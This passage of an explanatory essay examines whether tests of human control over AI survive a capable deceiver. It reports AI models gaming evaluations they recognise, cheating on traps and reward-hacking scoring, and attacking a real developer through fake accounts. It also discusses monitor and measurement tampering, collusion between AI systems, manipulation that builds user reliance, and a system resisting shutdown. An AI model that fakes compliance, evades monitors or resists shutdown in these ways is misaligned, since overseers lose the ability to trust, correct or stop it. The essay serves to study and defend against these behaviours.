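They could do this by withholding the assistant's warning on some planted errors, or by having the assistant give wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment that used wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists advice, supposedly from a new AI product, on mammograms. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the advice was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per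 cent among very experienced ones. A test that used only correct advice would not have revealed this dependence.

Reviewers can also check some cases that the AI assistant has not flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for US food assistance payments. If the AI flags only 60 per cent of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reach their target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 reach it by adding ordinary review.

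Neither method helps much if it relies on the same model that made the decisions. An assistant built on that model may miss the same errors, and testers who use the model to invent planted errors may leave out those it cannot recognise.

### Reviewers who cannot stop a decision

The strongest objection to relying on the catch rate is that a reviewer could catch every error and raise objections that change nothing. Such a reviewer has no control, in the earlier sense that a different decision by a person would lead to a different outcome. In TIP, for example, the test ends when the screener reports the threat, so the hit rate does not measure whether staff would then search the bag properly.

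Testers can follow each planted error to the final outcome. Suppose a reviewer flags 54 of 60 wrongly approved payments. Managers overrule 30 of the objections, and 14 of the remaining 24 payments go out before anyone acts. The reviewer's catch rate is 90 per cent, but the institution has stopped only 10 of the 60 payments, or 17 per cent.

Such a test needs invented applicants, or someone who can cancel a planted decision before it harms a real person. The managers must not know which cases are planted, because they lose nothing by accepting an objection to a fictional case. Some of the planted errors should also look expensive to correct, since an institution may listen to reviewers only when the correction is inexpensive.

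Managers may also prefer reviewers who do not object in writing, because a written objection can become evidence of liability against an institution that went ahead anyway. They can discourage objections without forbidding them, for example by requiring a long form for each rejection and a single click for each approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

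A planted error that a reviewer noticed but approved looks the same in the results as one they never saw. Testers can tell the two apart by asking reviewers in confidence, soon after the review, which cases they thought were wrong. If reviewers name many errors that they had approved, more training in spotting errors will not solve the problem.

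## Tests that the tested party can recognise

Planted errors stop measuring a reviewer's work once the reviewer can recognise them. The same applies to any test that the subject can recognise and respond to by immediately changing its behaviour. The best-documented example involves diesel cars, because engineers can measure their exhaust both during the official test and outside it.

### The Volkswagen case

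US regulators test new car models in a laboratory. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds and instruments analyse the exhaust. The car's computer can easily recognise these conditions. For example, the wheels turn but the steering wheel stays still, a clue mentioned in Intelex's *How Ignoring the Voice of the Customer (VoC) Reduces Customer Safety*. The US Environmental Protection Agency also listed speed, engine running time and air pressure among the inputs that Volkswagen's software used.

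When the software in Volkswagen's cars detected an emissions test, it turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving it made them less effective, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The cars therefore passed in the laboratory but emitted far more nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful pollutants, on the road.

The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, contracted West Virginia University to test European diesels on American roads. The university proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received $69,387, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). Thiruvengadam (2019), another member of the team, says luck played a major role in the discovery.

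Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them over five routes in California (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). One car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times that amount. The third generally met the standard but exceeded it about tenfold on hilly rural roads. West Virginia University later confirmed that the first two cars were Volkswagens (*WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, WVU Today, 2015).

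Both Volkswagens also went through the official test at a California Air Resources Board laboratory, where one emitted about half the limit and the other a little over a third. The researchers had found no fault codes in any of the three cars. Cold engines could not explain the difference between the road and laboratory results either, because the road tests started with warm engines, which normally pollute less.

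Thompson and colleagues drove one of the Volkswagens nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. Its nitrogen oxide emissions averaged six times the limit, but met it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. A road test on flat motorway alone could have missed the problem.

The study found a large gap but did not identify its cause, and it warned against generalising from three cars. Volkswagen recalled its diesels, but regulators continued to find high emissions and refused to approve the next year's models. The company then admitted to using the software. In September 2015, the EPA announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The case eventually covered about 590,000 vehicles in the United States. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

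### On-road testing in Europe

European regulators were already drafting an on-road test when the Volkswagen scandal broke. ICCT (2014) had collected data from 97 trips in 15 modern diesel cars and found that emissions averaged about seven times the European limit. Much of this gap could arise without illegal software. ICCT (2015) distinguishes Volkswagen's defeat device from the legal use of loopholes, where manufacturers followed the wording of the rules but ignored their purpose.

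The European Union's on-road test, in which a car carries portable instruments through town, country and motorway driving, became binding for new models in September 2017. The limit for diesels is 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, but the rules allow a higher figure on the road. This was originally partly to give manufacturers time to adapt and to allow for the lower precision of portable instruments.

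| New models from | Multiple of the limit allowed on the road | Milligrams per km |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |

Roadside measurements have generally found that diesels approved under these rules emit much less than those sold just before the rules took effect. The gap between test and road emissions has therefore narrowed a great deal, although many older cars are still in use. The gap may remain for some kinds of driving, because the rules restrict the temperature, altitude and driving style of a valid test, and a car that is clean within those limits can still be dirty outside them. A car could also, in principle, detect the test from the instruments attached to its exhaust.

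### What a pass is worth

Suppose a bad subject recognises a test 90 per cent of the time and behaves well whenever it does. Otherwise it behaves well 20 per cent of the time. Its chance of passing is

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92

If half of all subjects are bad and good ones always pass, as in the earlier paintings example, a pass raises the chance that a subject is good from 50 to only 52 per cent. If bad subjects could not recognise the test, a pass would raise that chance to 83 per cent.

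Repeating the test helps if the subject has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing to recognise it each time. It then takes 36 passes in a row to be 95 per cent confident that a subject is good. But often the same clue reveals every test, and Volkswagen's software, for example, would have recognised a laboratory run however many times it was repeated.

A subject can also suspect a test when there isn't one. Let *r* be how often it suspects a test during tests, *s* how often it does so during ordinary use, and *g* how often it behaves well when it suspects nothing. If suspicion always makes it behave well, the difference between its good behaviour in tests and in ordinary use is

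(*r* − *s*)(1 − *g*)

The table keeps *g* at 20 per cent.

| Suspects a test during tests | Suspects a test during ordinary use | Behaves well in tests | Behaves well in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 92% | 20% |
| 90% | 10% | 92% | 28% |
| 90% | 50% | 92% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| 30% | 10% | 44% | 28% |

The test result is the same in the first four cases, although behaviour in ordinary use ranges from bad to nearly perfect. The important quantity is the difference between *r* and *s*. A subject that always suspects a test cannot tell when to misbehave, so if Volkswagen's software had classified every journey as a laboratory run, the cars would have run cleanly on the road.

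Audits also deter less when the subject can recognise them. Suppose one case in ten is a test, and every misdeed during a test gets caught. A subject that cannot recognise tests faces a 10 per cent risk each time it misbehaves, so by the earlier inequality for when faking is worthwhile, a penalty of nine times the gain deters it. If the subject instead suspects a test in 90 per cent of tests and 10 per cent of ordinary cases, and misbehaves only when it does not suspect one, its risk each time falls to about 1.2 per cent, and the penalty has to be 81 times the gain.

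### AI models that suspect a test

Developers test AI models before release by placing them in invented situations where they could cheat or do damage. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text increasingly mentions that the situation may be a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

AI models' ability to recognise tests was already a practical problem in 2025. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of some tests of its Claude Haiku 4.5 model. The test scenarios included blackmail and attempted murder. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent how it would behave in a real emergency.

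The remarks have since become more common. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in nearly every case, the model considered that it might be in an evaluation of its behaviour. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than the company's other recent models, and acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

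Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research, a research lab, found that Chinese models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating them. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that their awareness had risen from almost nothing to near the level of American models within a few months.

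A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore examines the model's internal activity with interpretability tools and scores each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the evidence connects awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts reached that level for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. It criticises Anthropic for saying little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether the behaviour became better or worse.

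### Why suspicion is not recognition

All these figures measure *r*, how often a model suspects a test during tests, and not *s*, how often it suspects one in ordinary use. If a model suspects a test in nearly every test, and just as often while fixing a customer's spreadsheet, its suspicion does not distinguish tests from ordinary use. To measure *s*, a developer has to look for the same suspicion in ordinary use, with the same method and on otherwise similar tasks.

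A model can also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Under Anthropic's written principles, Claude may say that it suspects a test, but should behave as though the consequences may be real. If it does, its behaviour will not differ between tests and real use, however well it recognises tests.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models at OpenAI responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in evaluations and in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, whereas Volkswagen's cars did better in emissions tests than on the road.

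Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Saying that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference to the success rate, but naming an objective for the evaluation made a large difference. A correct objective moved the rate in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. The gap between evaluation and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. A model's guess about what a test is for may therefore matter more than whether it suspects that it is being tested.

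A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 fits this explanation. Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos with stronger safeguards against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Fable a task containing a deliberate opportunity to cheat. It cheated 34 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the same sentence, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

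The post calls these results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work on a single task. It also reports that Fable 5.2 seemed unusually honest across a set of such traps, but then exploited weaknesses in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. Low cheating rates on obvious traps may therefore be weak evidence about cheating elsewhere.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

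*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief that nothing was real may therefore have been more an excuse than a mistake.

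The table above assumes that suspicion leads to good behaviour. But constant suspicion is dangerous in a model that considers itself free to do harm in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it thinks the situation is simulated. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better in this scenario because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

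### What better tests cost

Surprise is usually the least expensive remedy. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that, a week after accusing Volkswagen, EPA told manufacturers it would add tests designed to find defeat devices. EPA did not say what the tests would be. An unannounced visit works well on a restaurant that needs a day to clean its kitchen, but software can change its behaviour instantly. A surprise test of software therefore helps only if it also lacks the signs by which the software recognised the old test.

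Testing on live cases removes more of the signs that reveal a test. It costs more per case, but a few cases are enough to detect a large difference. The sample-size formula for experiments on institutions gives about four cases per group to distinguish a 92 per cent rate of good behaviour from a 20 per cent rate, and about 255 to distinguish 92 from 84 per cent, though the formula is rough for samples as small as four. West Virginia University needed only three cars, and the contract cost about 12 cents for each vehicle in the eventual US case.

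Small excesses in emissions are harder to detect on the road because conditions vary so much. There was also no American on-road standard for cars, as one of the researchers pointed out in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017). For AI systems, the main drawback of live testing is the risk to other people. A tester cannot responsibly give a model a real chance to sabotage a hospital in the way they can let a car pollute for an afternoon.

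Measuring the outcomes of ordinary use gives the subject no test to recognise. ICCT (2020) suggests that more data on real-world emissions could reveal unidentified defeat devices. Roadside sensors can collect such data from thousands of passing cars without attaching anything to them. OpenAI has similarly begun to track how its models' behaviour differs between evaluations and real use.

Waiting for outcomes allows harm in the meantime. Volkswagen's test-detecting software was in cars from the 2009 model year, six years before regulators exposed it. Outcomes also come too late to guide a decision that nobody can reverse.

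Investigators need reliable records too. A car cannot edit a roadside sensor's data, but an AI system may have access to its own logs, and it writes the reasoning text that monitors read. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI system's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

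## Whether evidence of human control can survive a more capable forger

The tests described so far rely on something the subject can't reach, such as a roadside sensor, a secret lottery or a list of planted errors. A forger far more capable than the people checking it might gain access to any of these. Is there evidence of human control that even such a forger would find easier to produce by leaving humans in control than by faking it?

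Evidence that people control a system is reliable only if the system would lose more by faking obedience than by really following people's decisions. The relevant loss from faking is the least the system could lose with a convincing fake, including the risk of penalties. If it would lose 20 units by obeying and 50 by faking, it does best to obey. Greater capability tends to reduce the loss from faking. It can also increase the loss from obeying, because a system that could do more with its freedom gives up more by obeying. If the system would later lose 60 units by obeying and 25 by faking, the same evidence no longer shows whether it is obeying.

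Human control has so far meant that different decisions by people would lead to different outcomes. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, add that people must also be able to set their own goals. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them. On this definition, if a machine decides what people ask for, they lack control even when they get everything they ask for.

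### Authority without influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could keep their formal authority while losing their influence. Elections would continue and politicians would pass laws, but AI systems would recommend the laws, draft them and carry them out. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, because companies and governments that handed over more of their work to AI would outcompete those that did not.

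People steer institutions explicitly by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people's implicit control, which comes from institutions needing their work, matters more. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks cannot neglect them entirely. States funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and can be less responsive to them, and AI could put other governments in the same position.

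This dependence is close to an index of human influence. A general strike that stops the trains shows that the country needs its workers, whatever the government says about them. But the index can fail without any forgery, because a strike no longer stops the trains once machines can run them.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation, which roughly indicates whether people can understand it. These figures would be useful as long as nobody had a reason to manipulate them. But a company under pressure could reduce its count of AI decisions by having an employee sign each one.

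### Approval and reliance

A forger can influence how people answer when asked whether they feel in control. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to classify about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a delusion or scripting a message to a partner. Anthropic puts severe cases at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

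In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion were rated positively more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values or judgement, often with regret. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave high ratings, so approval was least useful as evidence when people had not noticed a problem.

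People who rate conversations may be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. The study also found no plot by the AI, since users mostly asked for the verdicts and scripts they received.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how a reward for approval could lead an adviser to build up reliance. The adviser can only talk, and the user can always ignore it. Let *ε* be the share of occasions on which the user follows the advice. In each round, the adviser gives either the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that makes the user more reliant, perhaps through flattery. A message that builds reliance changes *ε* as follows, where *η* is its strength:

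new *ε* = *ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*)

Approval rises with *ε*, because a user who defers to the adviser questions its answers less. In Oberman's numerical example, a message that builds reliance immediately lowers approval by 0.1. It then raises approval by 0.01 in every later round, given an *η* of 0.01 and no reliance at the start. The adviser values each round at 95 per cent of the one before.

The later gains from the first such message add up to 0.097 in a session of 15 rounds, which is too little to make sending it worthwhile, and to 0.102 in a session of 16 rounds, which is enough. If the relationship never ended, the adviser would build reliance for 64 rounds, until the user followed its advice 47 per cent of the time. It would do this even without any desire for power, and each message could look harmless on its own.

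The model assumes that reliance raises approval. Anthropic's ratings are consistent with this but do not establish it. The model also omits changes in what the user wants, which could make the loss harder to notice.

### Tampering with the instruments

A forger can also leave people's wishes alone and change what they see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI model that predicts what security cameras will show, and a planner that chooses actions whose predicted pictures look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The prediction model has information about the tampering because it has to predict the altered picture. The problem is how to get that information out of the model.

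Training the model to answer questions may not be enough. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that this could produce either a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the evidence. Both give the same answers to questions that people can check correctly. Their answers differ when the evidence misleads people, but people then can't tell from the answers which one they have.

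*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes a small version of the problem built in code. A program puts a diamond in a vault, and a protector and a robber then take actions. Three measurements check the shine, hardness and printed description of the vault's contents. In one example, the protector has rewritten the code for shine and description so that both always look right. The robber then takes the diamond and leaves a rock of the same hardness, so all three measurements indicate that the diamond is still there.

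In the difficult part of the training data, the diamond was missing in one in five cases where all three measurements looked right. The detection methods had to find these cases without being told the truth about any of them. They beat simple alternatives on most of the four datasets, but left considerable room for improvement.

Later results are also mixed. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) searched models' internal activity for signs of unusual behaviour. Its detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered the answers of 19 models while the models were writing them. Every model registered the change internally, but almost none could report it. A system may therefore fail to report information people need, even when it has that information and no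 reason to hide it.

A forger may not need to tamper with the instruments if it can persuade the people who choose them to adopt an easy test instead of a hard one. Those people read research on which tests work, and a capable system may have written much of it.

### What capability does not make cheaper

Even a more capable forger faces physical limits. A computer can't run without electricity, however clever its software. Checking a result can also be easier than producing it, as with machine-checked proofs, so people can verify some results they could never have found. Easier checking helps less with human control, because control depends on what would have happened if people had decided otherwise, and nobody knows how to write a short proof of that.

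Rival AI systems might expose each other's tampering, but they could also collude. Suppose tampering with a meter is worth 1,000 to one system, and another can earn a reward of 100 by reporting it. The tamperer can offer its rival 200 to keep quiet, and both gain. Rivalry helps most when the systems can't make such deals and people can check an accusation themselves, for example by reading a second meter.

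When a decision actually takes something valuable from a system, that is a real concession, whatever the system's motives. If people order a data centre to close and it closes, the system has lost the data centre. A system that gave up everything people asked it to would be obeying them. People still have to check that the loss is real and that nothing has replaced what was lost.

Five kinds of evidence try to make use of these limits.

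| Evidence | What it certifies | Cheapest fake | Does capability make the fake cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed approvals | Somebody used the right key | Persuade the signer | Yes |
| Randomly enforced vetoes | People can block the actions drawn | Propose spare actions | Yes, unless the action has no substitute |
| Physical custody | People can stop particular machines | Run a copy elsewhere | Yes, if the copy needs less hardware |
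| Drills without AI | People can cope alone | Prepare for the drill | Only a little, if the drill is a surprise |
| Accurate predictions | People understand the tested behaviour | Save surprises for untested cases | Yes |

### Signed approvals

The 2026 discoveries in cryptography suggest that capable systems may eventually forge some signatures outright, but persuading the real signer is usually easier. As a system improves, it will probably need fewer attempts to persuade a director if it has information about that director's worries.

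Requiring more signatures increases the effort needed to obtain them only in proportion to the number of signers. If persuading each director takes 10 units of effort, persuading five of nine directors, a majority, takes 50, even if the decision affects millions of people.

### Randomly enforced vetoes

A veto that nobody uses is weak evidence of human control, because a system could leave it in place and ensure that its holders never want to use it. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even a system that cares about everyone's welfare may have a reason to do this. If ten people out of eight billion hold the veto, harming all ten barely reduces total welfare. In Clark's model, if escaping the veto would gain the system 1 per cent of its goal, about 1 per cent of the population, or 80 million people, would have to hold the veto to deter it.

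The result assumes that the system simply adds up welfare, that the harm stays with the veto-holders, and that the system sees no value in correction. A system that thought it might be wrong about its goal would have a reason to keep the veto working. That is a good reason to build such systems, but it does not help people who can't tell whether theirs is one.

Random enforcement tests whether a veto still works. People could pick 5 per cent of a system's planned actions at random, block them and check that they don't happen. Blocking an action sets the system back if the action served its goals. The easiest way for the system to fake compliance is to propose more actions than those goals require. A system that needs 100 projects can propose 106, lose about five and still have enough.

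A more capable system can also reach the same end by other routes that people don't recognise. The test is stronger when the action has no substitute, such as opening the only power station in a region. But blocking such actions at random would also harm people the most. Delaying randomly chosen ones by a week would do less harm and still show whether people's order takes effect.

### Physical custody of power and computing

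People who control a building and its electricity supply can stop the machines inside. To fake this control, a forger would have to run the system somewhere else. A system that needs 10 megawatts, about as much as a small town, is hard to hide, but if better software let it run on 10 kilowatts, it would fit in a garage. A more capable forger would still need electricity, but could shrink the installation that inspectors have to find.

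Custody of the switch also means little if people are afraid to use it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) analyses an AI system whose only objective is to increase people's power to achieve their goals. In a simple model, the system usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because destruction would permanently remove help that they rely on. It may refuse even a pause if people can do much less without it. A system with a benevolent objective could therefore take away people's physical control over it because they rely on it.

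### Drills without AI

In a drill, people disconnect the AI systems and run a hospital, ministry or power grid themselves. If they succeed, they show that they can do without the systems for as long as the drill lasted. If they also have physical custody of the machines, a threat to switch them off becomes believable.

A system could prepare for a drill by stocking up on supplies, postponing difficult cases and leaving detailed instructions. More capable systems would prepare better. Organisers can counter this by choosing the dates at random, cutting off hidden sources of AI help and continuing until the preparations run out. The easiest way to pass is then to keep people competent, so of the five, drills come closest to staying hard to fake. However, they show only that people could take over, and a system may still make every decision on the days when it is running.

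Drills also sacrifice more work as AI improves. If a hospital can treat 100 patients a day without AI and 300 with it, a week-long drill without AI means 1,400 fewer treatments. If AI later raises the number to 1,000 a day, the same drill means 6,300 fewer. Managers will have good reasons to shorten the drills or limit them to easy departments, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone.

### Predicting the system

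Forecasters could write down what they expect a system to do in a set of cases, then compare their forecasts with what it does. Some forecasts should cover how it would respond to different human decisions, because accurate prediction alone doesn't show control; people can predict an eclipse without controlling it.

A system can fake predictability by behaving as expected in ordinary cases and deviating only in rare, important ones, much as an institution can fake obedience by yielding on trivial matters. A more capable system can do this more easily, because if it understands the forecasters, it can work out which cases they aren't checking. If it recognises tests, it can also behave as expected during them and deviate only in real use.

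A system would give something up by being predictable everywhere, but people might not want that. A system that does a job much better than people can will often surprise them. An amateur chess player can predict that a grandmaster will win, but not which moves the grandmaster will make. Poor forecasts of a system's behavior are therefore weak evidence that people have lost control of it.

### Measures of power

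Researchers have also tried to measure people's power directly. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) treats voting power and freedom of choice as special cases of influence over an outcome. Like RAND's model of decisive coalitions, this approach requires analysts to know the rules that actually determine decisions.

Empowerment, a measure Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, captures how much a person's actions can determine what happens next. If a person has *k* actions that each reliably lead to a different outcome, their empowerment is log₂ *k* bits. More of these options therefore always mean more power by this measure, but one objection is that options nobody understands do not empower anyone.

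Heitzig and Potham count the goals that people can achieve, allowing for mistakes. If *C* is the chance that a person achieves a particular goal, their measure in its simplest form is

power = log₂(sum of *C*² over all possible goals)

The table shows both measures for someone who is 21 times as likely to choose the option they want as any particular other option.

| Options | Chance of choosing the right one | Klyubin's measure | Heitzig and Potham's measure |
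|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 1.0 bits | 0.9 bits |
| 20 | 53% | 4.3 bits | 2.5 bits |
| 200 | 10% | 7.6 bits | 0.9 bits |

This person has no more power with 200 options than with two. An AI system could overwhelm people with choices and score well on Klyubin's measure while making them less able to get what they want.

Heitzig and Potham's measure also gives some protection against a system that shapes people's preferences, because it counts goals that people might have as well as those they do have. If a system persuades everyone to want coffee and then serves nothing else, everyone is satisfied, but their power over what they drink is zero, since they have only one option and log₂ 1 = 0.

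But the values of *C* come from a model of how people behave, and whoever supplies the model can make people look more capable than they are. Heitzig and Potham warn that convenient but inaccurate models could lead to wishful thinking. They also acknowledge that their system might give people false beliefs about each other when this would help them achieve more goals.

Oberman uses a stricter measure, which counts only what people could secure if the adviser gave the worst possible advice. Someone who follows advice 90 per cent of the time might get a result worth 1 in every round because the advice is good. If bad advice would make the result worthless, this person can guarantee an average of only 0.1. The other 0.9 depends on the adviser's goodwill, and measuring results alone would not reveal that dependence. The mammogram experiment with wrong advice tested something similar, but giving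 people bad advice about real decisions would harm them.

### Control now and control later

People can pass every test of whether they have control now while losing the means to keep it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence with no realistic way ever to restore it. Evidence about lasting control therefore has to cover people's ability to regain influence as well as the influence they have now.

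Suppose 1,000 engineers can run a power grid by hand, their number falls by 5 per cent a year, and running the grid and training successors takes at least 200 of them. Annual drills would succeed for 31 years, and then there would be too few engineers to rebuild the workforce. Testers would foresee the shortage only if they recorded how many engineers could still do the work, not just whether each drill succeeded.

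Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulates a similar decline across whole institutions. People still vote, but their capacity to challenge AI decisions falls so low that institutions will not pay to rebuild it. This takes 15 to 20 years without safeguards and 25 to 35 years with them. These timespans depend on assumed rates of decline, so they are not forecasts, but they illustrate how a safeguard can delay a loss without preventing it.

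Oberman proves that, in the advice model, certifying a low level of reliance at deployment puts no useful limit on later losses, because the conversations themselves change how much people rely on the adviser. A cap on influence that the adviser can't raise does limit how much control people lose through reliance. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance. Neither measure reverses what people have already done on its advice or restores skills they have lost.

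Such limits also have to last. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more companies and countries gain by evading it. Oberman points out that the people in the institutions that would enforce a cap use AI themselves. A limit that starts outside the system's influence may therefore come under it later.
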